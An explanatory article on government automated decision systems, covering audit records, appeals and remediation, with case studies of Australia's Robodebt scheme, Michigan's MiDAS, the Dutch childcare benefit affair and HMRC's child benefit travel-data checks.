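# Automated decisions in government: audit logs, appeals and the correction of errors

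## What are automated decision systems in government, and how does a case pass through one?

An automated decision system is software that makes an official decision about a person, or produces a score, match or draft that an official then acts on. Public agencies use these systems to decide who receives a benefit, who is investigated, how much care a disabled person gets and whom the police watch. The practice is common and predates the current interest in AI. A 2024 report found it in every portfolio of the New South Wales government, according to *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Parliament of Australia inquiry into artificial intelligence. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) argues that the problems to expect from new tools are mostly familiar, such as opaque decisions and persistent suspicion of people who claim welfare.

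Governments disagree about what counts as an automated decision system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as worded in April 2023, applies to any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes software that only applies a published formula or a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. Australian bodies use a broader definition. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide from the office that investigates complaints about federal agencies, includes software that calculates a payment from a formula in an Act. In *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the Australian information regulator (OAIC) wants agencies to disclose every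 type of automated decision-making they use, including simple calculators.

The wider definition is better for studying errors, because a formula can contain the wrong number and an agency can wrongly assume that the law leaves nothing to judgment. Two Australian agencies made the latter mistake and unlawfully cancelled hundreds of people's income support between 2022 and 2024.

### Four kinds of tool

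A rule-based calculation applies conditions and formulas that people have written, such as reducing a payment by a specified amount if earnings exceed a threshold. The same facts always give the same result, and anyone with the rule and the facts can check it by hand. Zajko considers such tools well suited to screening for eligibility. They typically go wrong when a rule is incorrect or outdated, because the software applies it to everyone.

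A data match compares records held by two bodies and lists the people whose details disagree. Zajko recounts that by the mid-2000s, Dutch authorities were looking for welfare fraud by comparing the water used at an address with the number of people who claimed to live there. An odd reading might come from a false declaration, a broken meter or a month in hospital, so a mismatch is only a reason for an official to ask questions.

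A risk score is a number that ranks people by their predicted chance of fraud, error or crime. Software usually calculates it using machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases instead of following a written rule. The score reflects past outcomes for people with similar recorded features, and it depends on whom the agency investigated before. If inspectors spent years checking one group, the files will contain more proven fraud from that group, and a model trained on those files can lead inspectors to check the same group again.

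The newest kind of output is text drafted by a language model, a program that generates prose by predicting which words are likely to come next. An official might receive a summary of a claimant's file or a draft of the letter refusing the claim. The summary may omit a decisive fact or include one that appears nowhere in the file. Such text is also harder to check, because generative AI can produce different content from the same input, as Professor Jie Lu told the Australian inquiry. Running the model again therefore proves little about what it produced the first time, so the agency has to keep the text that the official read.

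### Deciding and selecting

Some systems issue decisions themselves, while others select cases or supply information about them and leave the decision to an official. European data protection law sets higher standards only for decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a broader definition that also covers information on which a human bases a decision "in whole or in part". The Canadian directive also applies when an officer makes the final decision after seeing a score or a summary.

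Selection is included because being chosen for investigation can itself affect a person. The Government of Canada lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an example of an administrative decision, meaning an official decision that could affect a person's rights, privileges or interests. The person under investigation has to find old payslips, attend interviews and perhaps manage without money during the check. She may have nothing to appeal against yet, because nobody has formally refused her anything.

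Some invented figures show how many people can end up in that position. Suppose a benefit has 100,000 recipients, of whom 2,000 are overpaid. A risk score flags 5,000 people, including 1,000 of the overpaid. The score's precision, the share of flagged people who were overpaid, is 1,000 divided by 5,000, or 20 per cent. Picking people at random would give a precision of 2 per cent, so the score is ten times better than chance. But the other 4,000 people flagged are false positives, meaning they were not overpaid. Even if officials decide all 5,000 cases correctly, those 4,000 people will have been investigated needlessly.

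### Why agencies automate, and why their errors weigh more

Agencies handle very large numbers of claims, and software processes each one faster and more cheaply than an official. The Parliament of Australia records the usual argument for using it, which is that decisions become more efficient, accurate and consistent, and staff are freed from routine work. Consistency is a real benefit, because a fixed rule treats identical claims the same way and two officials may not.

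The same consistency means that a mistake in a rule affects everyone the rule applies to. In evidence to the inquiry, Monash University argued that patterns of bias in AI systems are easier to identify, and so quicker to remedy, than human bias. That seems right in principle, but it depends on the agency keeping searchable records and on someone searching them.

Errors by the state are also harder to escape than errors by a firm, because a claimant has only one benefits agency, while a customer whom one insurer treats badly can try another. Cobbe and colleagues observe that people often have little real choice but to submit to automated decisions.

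The other difference is that a public agency may do only what the law permits, while a firm can largely choose its own rules for whom to serve. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore advises that legislation must authorise each rule in a system, and that internal policy cannot override an Act. An agency's decision can be unlawful even if the arithmetic is correct and the result is sensible.

The difficulty is greatest where a statute gives an official discretion, typically by providing that the official "may" do something. The official then has to weigh the person's circumstances. Australian courts have not settled whether a human must personally exercise every such discretion, and the Ombudsman tells agencies to get independent legal advice before automating one.

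### One claim, step by step

Dana, an invented claimant, works part-time and receives an income supplement. The full rate is $400 a fortnight. The law allows her to earn $200 a fortnight without any reduction, and takes 50 cents off the payment for each dollar above that. This limit was $150 until July, and nobody has updated the software. Dana earns $300 a fortnight, so she is entitled to 400 − 0.5 × (300 − 200) = $350, but the software calculates 400 − 0.5 × (300 − 150) = $325.

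Two kinds of records will help find the missing $25. An audit log lists, in time order, what a system and its users did. A decision record gives the details of one decision: its inputs, the version of the rule or model, the output, the person responsible and the reasons.

Dana starts her claim by typing her earnings into a web form, and the tax office sends the agency a payroll file. The agency might attach the file to another woman with the same name, or read a month's pay as a fortnight's. Two databases may also define "income" differently, which the Ombudsman wants agencies to resolve early in a project. A stored copy of each input, with its source and arrival time, would expose these errors, as would a copy of the question Dana saw on her screen.

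Next the software applies the rule. The error at this step is the old threshold, and the record that would expose it is the rule's version, with its dates and the section of the Act it is based on. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that systems be able to run earlier versions, because agencies sometimes have to make backdated decisions. Agencies can then also replay a past decision, which means running it again from its record to see whether the result is the same. Replaying Dana's case would return $325 again, confirming that the software did what its programmers wrote. Only a comparison with the Act would show that they wrote the wrong figure. If the agency used a risk score instead of a formula, it would need the version of the model and the score it produced.

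The payroll file covers a different fortnight, so a data match finds a discrepancy and the system passes the claim to an official. He looks at Dana's payslip, accepts her figure and approves the $325. He has the power to override the system, replacing its output with his own judgment, but he has no reason to suspect the threshold. Other officials might approve without looking, or find that the screen has no place to enter unusual circumstances. A record would distinguish these cases if it showed what the screen displayed, what the official changed and why. An override also raises the legal question of whether the claimant can have the substituted decision reviewed on its merits, which the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) covers for those preparing Australian legislation.

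The $325 now becomes an official decision. Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025), Australian legislation that authorises automated decisions must nominate a responsible person by position or title, usually by treating the system's decision as that person's own. The possible error here is a decision that nobody had the power to make, so the record should show the responsible office and the legal power for the decision.

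Dana then receives a notice, the message that tells a person what the agency decided, why, and how to challenge it. If the letter gave only the amount, she could not spot the mistake. In its guidance, the Ombudsman rejects a bare printout of the outcome but allows agencies to leave complex calculations out of the letter if they supply them on request. Dana would then have to request the calculation to find the mistake, because the $150 appears only there. A dated copy of the letter would show whether the notice was defective, for example because it was out of date. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes a February 2025 letter in which Services Australia, which pays Australian benefits, told a job seeker that another failure to meet requirements might end the payment, although the government had paused such cancellations months before.

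Suppose an adviser notices the threshold and Dana asks for an internal review, in which the agency that made the decision looks at it again. The reviewer enters her earnings into the same software, gets $325 and confirms the decision. His notes, if he kept any, would show that he repeated the calculation without opening the Act.

Dana then makes an external appeal, a challenge before a tribunal or court independent of the agency. An incomplete file could make it impossible to reconstruct the calculation, but in this case the audit log is intact. The tribunal compares the log with the Act and sets the payment at $350.

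The last step is repayment. Ten fortnights have passed since July, so the agency owes Dana $250. It might mistakenly pay her only from the date of her appeal. A ledger that lists each past payment next to the corrected amount would show this error.

### Correcting one decision and correcting the rule

Dana has her money, but the software still contains the old threshold. Every claimant who earns between $200 and $950 a fortnight is losing the same $25. If there are 40,000 of them, the agency underpays them by a total of $1 million each fortnight, and most of them don't know it. Updating the threshold would prevent new losses but wouldn't repay past ones. The agency also owes remediation, which means finding everyone affected by the error, correcting their decisions, and repaying or compensating them. To do this, it must be able to retrieve every decision made under the faulty version of the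 rule. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records that support reviews of both individual decisions and the whole process, starting from when the system is commissioned.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes a real error of this type, the Australian cancellations mentioned earlier. Under the framework, job seekers who repeatedly missed compulsory tasks could lose their income support. Until April 2022, the law provided that the government "must" reduce or cancel the payment if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", which meant that an official also had to consider whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances. But the computer system went on cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse, without anyone having considered whether the penalty was suitable.

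The employment department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice, so it had planned no changes. Its policy staff assumed that the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. Quality checks at both agencies missed the problem. By the time the department's head paused the cancellations in July 2024, there had been 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people, each of whom stood to lose four weeks' income.

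The department was slow to put this right. It chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if officials had used the discretion lawfully, and it examined cases one by one because its compensation scheme required evidence of actual loss. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that 604 people had received A$872,963.80 by 1 December 2025, an average of about A$1,445. It is fair for a compensation scheme to consider whether a person would have lost the payment anyway, but the Ombudsman judged it unfair that people who disputed the department's answer or claimed further losses had to produce evidence about events up to three years old when the government had made the error.

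The Commonwealth Ombudsman had already advised agencies to plan for large-scale errors before putting a system into use. The options ranged from suspending the decisions and remaking them individually to granting one waiver that covers everyone affected.

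## How did Robodebt turn averaged income into unlawful debts?

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used tax records to claim back welfare payments, often from people who had received the right amount. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits offices known as Centrelink, piloted it in 2015, launched it online in 2016 and kept it going in various forms until 2020. Software divided a person's yearly earnings into equal fortnightly amounts, and the department treated these as proof of what the person had earned while claiming. The fault was in the scheme's design, unlike in Dana's invented case, where nobody had updated a figure.

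The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and obtained over 958,000 government documents. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of how the scheme worked and why warnings against it had so little effect.

### From a tax record to a debt

Australian employers tell the tax office how much they paid each worker in the financial year, which runs from July to June. Human Services used a computer to compare those totals with the earnings that people on benefits had declared. When the two did not match, it wrote to the person and asked them to explain the difference online.

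If the person didn't reply, or gave an explanation the department rejected, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had named. If the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the department presumed it had overpaid them. It demanded the money back and added a 10 per cent penalty, which it called a "recovery fee". It deducted the debt from the payments of people still on benefit. Former recipients had to agree to a repayment plan, and those who did not respond could face debt collectors or lose their tax refunds.

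People who agreed with the letter could end up owing as much as people who ignored it. The website asked them to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned, and some did so because the yearly total was correct. Nobody warned them that the department would then average that total, often over a whole year when they had worked for only a few months.

### A worked example

Leo, an invented student, works full time from July to December and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. In January he returns to university, and for the next 13 fortnights he earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under the simplified rule used here, he can earn A$100 a fortnight without any reduction and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

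His employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce his benefit by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450.

| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit Leo received | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none claimed | A$500 |
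| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | A$50 |

The software calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, and the penalty raises the demand to A$6,435. The true debt is zero, because Leo earned nothing in any fortnight for which he claimed.

Suppose a classmate claims the same benefit from January to June but earns A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and declares none of it. She does owe A$5,850. Her employer also reports A$26,000, so nobody can tell from the tax record which of the two students owes money.

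The result also depended on the dates the employer gave. If Leo's employer had reported that he worked only from July to December, the software would have averaged his pay over those 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

Uneven earnings like Leo's are common among people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, says in Austaxpolicy that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for people who do not work standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the tax year and the academic year do not line up.

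Human Services had evidence of the problem before the launch. In 2014, it compared debts calculated by averaging with the amounts that staff had calculated manually, and just over 95 per cent differed, according to a government summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The method therefore almost never gave the right figure. The comparison would count even a debt that was slightly too high or too low, so the result doesn't mean that 95 per cent of the people owed nothing.

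### Why the averaging was unlawful

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's entitlement depends on their actual income in each fortnight, so that someone who earns little or nothing in a fortnight gets support when they need it. Leo was entitled to his benefit from January because he had no wage from then on, whatever he had earned before Christmas.

The Act permits averaging in a few specified circumstances, and an official could reasonably rely on it if a recipient confirmed that she had earned the same amount every fortnight. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement. An internal paper from June 2014 cited one of the Act's narrow provisions as authority for averaging in general. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet summary describes this as a complete misunderstanding.

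The department also needed evidence that each debt existed, and a person's failure to answer a letter is not evidence of what they earned in a particular fortnight. To apply the penalty lawfully, it also needed evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income. The Royal Commission found no sign that anyone had considered this requirement. Nor had anyone worked out what legal power the department had to demand information in its letters, which used phrases such as "You need to tell us".

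### What officials had done before

Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years, but it had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year officials selected about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. An officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay records. In Leo's case, those records would have shown that his wages stopped in December.

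Robodebt left out this work because the savings depended on doing without it. The government expected the budget package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from income matching. The original plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. At the old pace, officers would have reviewed about 60,000 in three years. After the full launch in September 2016, Human Services sent 20,000 notifications a week, equal to the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

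Recipients now had to find the evidence, though they were worse placed to do so than the department. The department could compel employers to produce payroll records, but former employees could only ask for them. Some employers had gone out of business and others were unhelpful. The letters covered earnings from up to five years earlier, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff also left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

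Many people never saw the letters, because the Department of Human Services sent them to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients had stopped checking. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The department went ahead without properly evaluating the pilots. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those subject to the online system.

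The online system also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted income that a person had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice if an employer's name appeared in two different versions. Fixing these faults would not have changed Leo's debt of A$5,850.

### The legal advice of 2014

Human Services needed the cooperation of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law and policy. In late 2014, that department's lawyers advised that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", and its policy staff added that the amount could be wrong.

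In February 2015, Human Services acknowledged in a paper to ministers that Social Services believed the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary legislation.

Less than two weeks later, officials had drafted a Cabinet submission claiming that no legislation was necessary. They had not changed the scheme, but they had left out any mention of averaging and added an assurance that the proposal would not alter how the department assessed income or calculated overpayments. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March 2015.

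To make the scheme lawful, Parliament would have had to change the rules for payments people had received years earlier. The Royal Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition. Without a bill, the government did not have to explain income averaging in a public debate.

### Why winning at the tribunal did not change the rule

By December 2016, newspapers were running many stories about demonstrably wrong debts, and reported that some people first heard of theirs from a debt collector. They also reported a young man's suicide. That month, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare bodies, wrote to the minister to explain that averaging produced inaccurate debts.

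A recipient could ask for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set a debt aside. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, asked the department specific legal questions and invited it to a hearing. The department sent written submissions that left two of his questions unanswered, and nobody attended the hearing. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment and that the method was unlawful. The government accepted the same conclusion in November 2019.

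Other members reached similar views. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a lecture by a judge who was then the tribunal's president, counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and around 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case. About four in five of these decisions therefore went against the department, though the count includes some from after the scheme ended.

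Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in each case, typically by obtaining other evidence and recalculating that person's debt, but it kept averaging everyone else's income. Nothing in the tribunal's procedure prevented this. First-level hearings were private, usually with only the applicant present, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. A recipient who appealed in 2018 had no way to learn that other people had already won on the same argument, and the department did not tell her or the tribunal member hearing her case. She had probably struggled to appeal at all, because the debt notice had not explained the calculation.

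The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, which usually did publish its decisions, but it never did. Kyrou recounts that the department's lawyers found no error of law in the adverse rulings, and so no ground for a challenge. The department should then have stopped averaging or, if the rulings were wrong, appealed. It justified doing neither by saying that some tribunal members still accepted the method, but disagreement among members was a good reason to seek an authoritative answer.

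One internal document suggests another motive. In May 2018, an official recommended against a challenge because it would bring averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

Staff knew that they were losing cases. The exhibits of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme include an internal email about a third debt that the tribunal had set aside, with "now there's a fourth!" in its subject line. But nobody told the secretary of Social Services about these rulings, although the secretary had a legal duty to consider relevant tribunal decisions. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted that she had never read the 2017 ruling. Her staff were therefore reviewing debts under a rule that the tribunal had rejected.

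The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal publish its significant first-level decisions, and the law that created the tribunal's successor requires this. Kyrou believes the new arrangements would have led the tribunal to confront the scheme by March 2017, but he concedes that a department could still avoid a ruling by offering to settle.

### How the Ombudsman came to clear the scheme

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in January 2017. The Department of Social Services then obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who advised that it could rely on averaged income "as a last resort" if a recipient had been given the chance to provide information and had not done so. The lawyer cited no statute or court decision in support. The Ombudsman has since advised agencies to find legal authority for every automated rule.

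Officials gave the Ombudsman this opinion and withheld the one from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, they handed it over but said that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme so that recipients could correct the tax data, and that legislation was therefore no longer necessary. The Royal Commission found that this was untrue, because the original proposal had already included that opportunity.

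The Ombudsman's April 2017 report criticised many technical problems but accepted that the debts were accurate based on the information available and that the system's rules reflected the law. Human Services employees had contributed a good deal to the text. The Ombudsman raised the question of the scheme's legality again in 2018, but the department persuaded him to leave it out of his 2019 follow-up report. Because he had doubts and did not press them in public, the officials' deception only partly explains the failure.

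### The government's defence

Under Robodebt, the department began raising debts from income averages that nobody had confirmed. Ministers presented the scheme as a duty to taxpayers and maintained that it used the same method as before. They were partly right, since some recipients had been overpaid, the data matching was old, and officials had sometimes averaged income in the past.

Officials also argued that they averaged income only as a last resort, when a person had not provided anything better. The department's own figures make this hard to accept, because by January 2017 averaging had produced debts for three-quarters of the people in the online system. Officials also claimed that averaged tax data was the best evidence available, but this was true only because the department had stopped asking employers for payroll records.

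After April 2017, the government's main answer to critics was the Ombudsman's report. Ministers and officials cited it to journalists, opposition politicians, welfare organisations and a Senate committee as proof that the scheme was lawful.

### The court cases and the end of the scheme

In mid-2018, one of the tribunal's rulings finally prompted Social Services to consult an outside law firm, Clayton Utz. In August, the firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. Social Services never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft.

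Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised Human Services in March that averaging could not establish a debt for someone whose income had varied. The department recalculated the debt from other evidence, reached zero and hoped the case would end there, rather than defend its method and obtain a ruling. At its lawyers' suggestion, it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion.

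He replied in September 2019 that averaged data could not show that a debt existed unless other evidence showed that the person had earned a steady income throughout the period the employer had reported. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, in November 2019. As part of the settlement, the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The court made this declaration with the government's agreement and without a contested trial, although the case is often described as a defeat for the government.

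On 19 November 2019, shortly before the *Amato* settlement became final, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. On the same day, recipients began a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the part of the case about money it had wrongly collected. The government soon announced that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and it scrapped the scheme.

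### Refunds and settlements

The Royal Commission reported refunds of A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The government's announcement in May 2020 counted debts instead of people, and referred to 470,000 wrongly issued debts, of which one person could have several. In October 2022 the next government dropped the debts of 197,000 people still under review. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* referred in July 2023 to more than 500,000 victims.

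The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. Press reports valued the settlement at about A$1.8 billion when the Federal Court approved it in June 2021, but nearly all of that was the refunds and cancelled debts. Later inquiries found misconduct by officials, and the claimants' lawyers then sought to reopen the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

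Robodebt also failed to save money. By September 2019, the government had spent A$606 million on it and recovered A$785 million, a gain of A$179 million before the refunds began.

### Findings against officials

In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It blamed officials who had misled Cabinet and the Ombudsman, and a political climate in which ministers wanted savings and exaggerated welfare fraud. In a sealed chapter, it referred individuals to other bodies for investigation. The public service's disciplinary inquiry ended in September 2024 with several fines and demotions.

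Six of the referrals went to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate and later reversed that decision. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found serious corrupt conduct by two former officials. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services.

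It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Its findings required proof only on the balance of probabilities, while a conviction would require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The law also does not allow a criminal court to hear key admissions from the investigation.

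## Why do fraud checks stop payments to people who did nothing wrong?

Robodebt raised false debts because its method was wrong. But even a lawful check that works fairly well can flag more honest people than dishonest ones, because fraud is rare.

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 2,000 of the claims are fraudulent. A model flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims, which is 1,600, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 98,000, which is 4,900. Of the 6,500 people it flags, about three in four have done nothing wrong.

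This model classifies 94,700 of the 100,000 claims correctly, so the agency could truthfully call it almost 95 per cent accurate, but a model that never flagged anybody would be 98 per cent accurate.

In general, precision = cp / (cp + f(1 − p)). Here p is the share of claims that are fraudulent, c is the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags, and f is the share of honest claims that it flags. With c at 80 per cent and f at 5 per cent, the result depends heavily on how common fraud is:

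| Fraudulent claims per 100,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 4,975 | 7% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |

A model that performs well in a pilot on suspicious cases can therefore do badly when an agency runs it on everyone. For half of its flags to be correct when 2,000 claims are fraudulent, the agency would have to cut its false flags from 5 per cent of honest claims to about 1.6 per cent without missing any more fraud.

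Official loss figures give only a rough idea of p. *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown* (Dunton, 2026) reports that benefit overpayments in Britain came to £9.5 billion in 2024-25, or 3.3 per cent of spending. That percentage is a share of money rather than of claimants, and it includes officials' mistakes as well as fraud.

### When the payment stops

A false flag does little harm if an official checks the file, sees nothing wrong and leaves the payment alone, but much more if the payment stops before that check.

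Suppose the benefit in the example is £27 a week and each check takes six weeks. If the agency stops all 6,500 payments at the start, it withholds £162 from each of the 4,900 honest claimants, about £794,000 in total. If it keeps paying until the checks finish, it pays about £259,000 to the 1,600 fraudulent claimants. Whenever precision is below 50 per cent and the payments are equal, stopping payments during the checks withholds more from honest claimants than from fraudulent ones.

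The money withheld from honest claimants is not equivalent to the money paid to fraudulent ones. The agency can pay honest claimants later, but it may never recover what it paid to the others. However, a late payment doesn't undo a missed rent payment, and an honest claimant who cannot produce the right documents in time may never get her money.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using software called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment insurance. Over two years, it accused more than 40,000 people of fraud without any human involvement (Gilman, 2026, *Code and Consequences*). The state demanded repayment plus a 400 per cent penalty, so someone who had supposedly been overpaid $1,000 was billed $5,000.

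MiDAS looked for conflicts between what claimants had reported and other records, such as their employers'. According to a 2019 federal appeals court opinion in a lawsuit by some of the accused, the system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer used, and recorded fraud if she didn't answer within ten days. The questionnaire asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to the money. MiDAS could also average a person's earnings over a quarter, an error that Robodebt repeated on a larger scale.

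Fraud requires intent, and a discrepancy between two records is not evidence of intent. Gilman lists the failure to distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes among the system's main flaws, along with incomplete data, wrong calculations and notices that led people to admit fraud without meaning to.

The most quoted figure about MiDAS is that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong. Gilman attributes it to a later audit. Press reports from the time connect it with the state agency's review of 22,427 fraud findings that the software made alone, of which 20,965 turned out not to involve fraud. If those reports are right, the figure doesn't cover all 40,000 accusations or every fraud decision in the state. Some people cleared of fraud may also still have owed money, because an honest claimant can be overpaid.

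The reported error rate of about 44 per cent for cases in which staff took part is less well documented and should be treated as provisional. Even if it is right, it does not prove that staff prevented half of the errors, because the cases they handled may have been different from the start.

Gilman reports that more than a thousand of the accused declared bankruptcy, and that damaged credit scores kept people from getting homes and jobs. In 2015 Michigan stopped letting the software make fraud findings alone, then reviewed past cases and refunded money. In 2022 its supreme court let claimants seek damages from the state, which agreed to a $20 million settlement that year.

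### The Dutch childcare benefit

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance each month and settled the final amount after the year ended. A family could receive more than €10,000 a year. From 2013 the authority chose which applications its staff should check using a risk model trained on earlier ones. The staff had to look for a fault in these applications without knowing why the model had scored them highly.

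One of the model's features was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. Even if officials had judged every file the same way, more foreign parents would have come under scrutiny, so more of them would have had to produce old invoices and bank statements.

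Officials also selected parents without the model. When an anti-fraud team suspected a childminding agency, it could stop the benefit of every parent who used that agency. In 2017 the Dutch ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families who used one agency. Officials had stopped their payments before establishing that the families had done anything wrong.

The repayment rule made the consequences so severe. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and a parent who could not prove that she had paid her whole share lost the right to any benefit for that year. For example, if childcare cost €14,000, the benefit covered €12,000 and the parent could prove that she had paid only €1,900 of her €2,000 share, she had to repay the full €12,000. If the benefit had instead been reduced in proportion to the costs she could prove, she would have had to repay about €86.

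The tax authority interpreted the statute as requiring this, although the statute did not clearly do so. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld that interpretation for years before abandoning it in October 2019.

The strict rule also made the checks look more successful than they were. If officials can take back a whole year's benefit because of a missing receipt, they will find many "wrong" claims, and a model trained on their decisions will partly predict who keeps poor records.

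Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. This figure includes people whom officials selected in other ways, so it doesn't measure the model's errors. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and compensation took years longer. Some accounts attribute the errors to SyRI, a separate Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud.

### British child benefit and the missing return flights

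The evidence from Britain is much better, because auditors have published how many cases were flagged and what happened to them. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who normally have to live in the UK. After a claim starts, HMRC may have no further contact with the parent until the child is 16, so it can keep paying a family for years after it emigrates.

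HMRC therefore arranged to compare its records with travel data held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes the result.

In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. It had warned HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived. The records were mainly passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so they included people who then missed or cancelled their flight.

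HMRC staff removed 79 people for reasons such as a death or a posting abroad as a government employee, and another 527 because payroll records from the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) tax system indicated that they were still working in Britain. Of the remaining 3,656, HMRC found 2,245, or 61 per cent, to be ineligible. Those 2,245 were about 1.1 per cent of the original sample, so the flight data and the preliminary checks had picked out ineligible claimants effectively.

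HMRC stopped all 3,656 child benefit payments when it opened the enquiries, and 1,411 of them belonged to eligible families. It took the high rate of ineligible claims as confirmation that immediate suspension was the right policy. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal report that gave another reason: suspension would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". That probably works, but it uses the loss of income to get people to answer a letter.

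The full scheme began in August 2025 without the payroll check at the start. HMRC had expected to use experienced compliance staff, but they were not available in time. It judged the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. The decision came from a workshop of operational staff, analysts and policy officials in May. No senior official had overall responsibility for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

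HMRC also lengthened the letter it sent to people who had travelled to most European countries, to 14 pages with 73 questions. Families had to find travel tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from their doctor. In its assessment before the launch, HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants.

The third change was an accident. The pilot had searched for absences over the past 12 months, but the Home Office now searched the past five years, and HMRC didn't notice until the scheme had started. As a result, some parents came under suspicion for an absence that had ended before their child was born.

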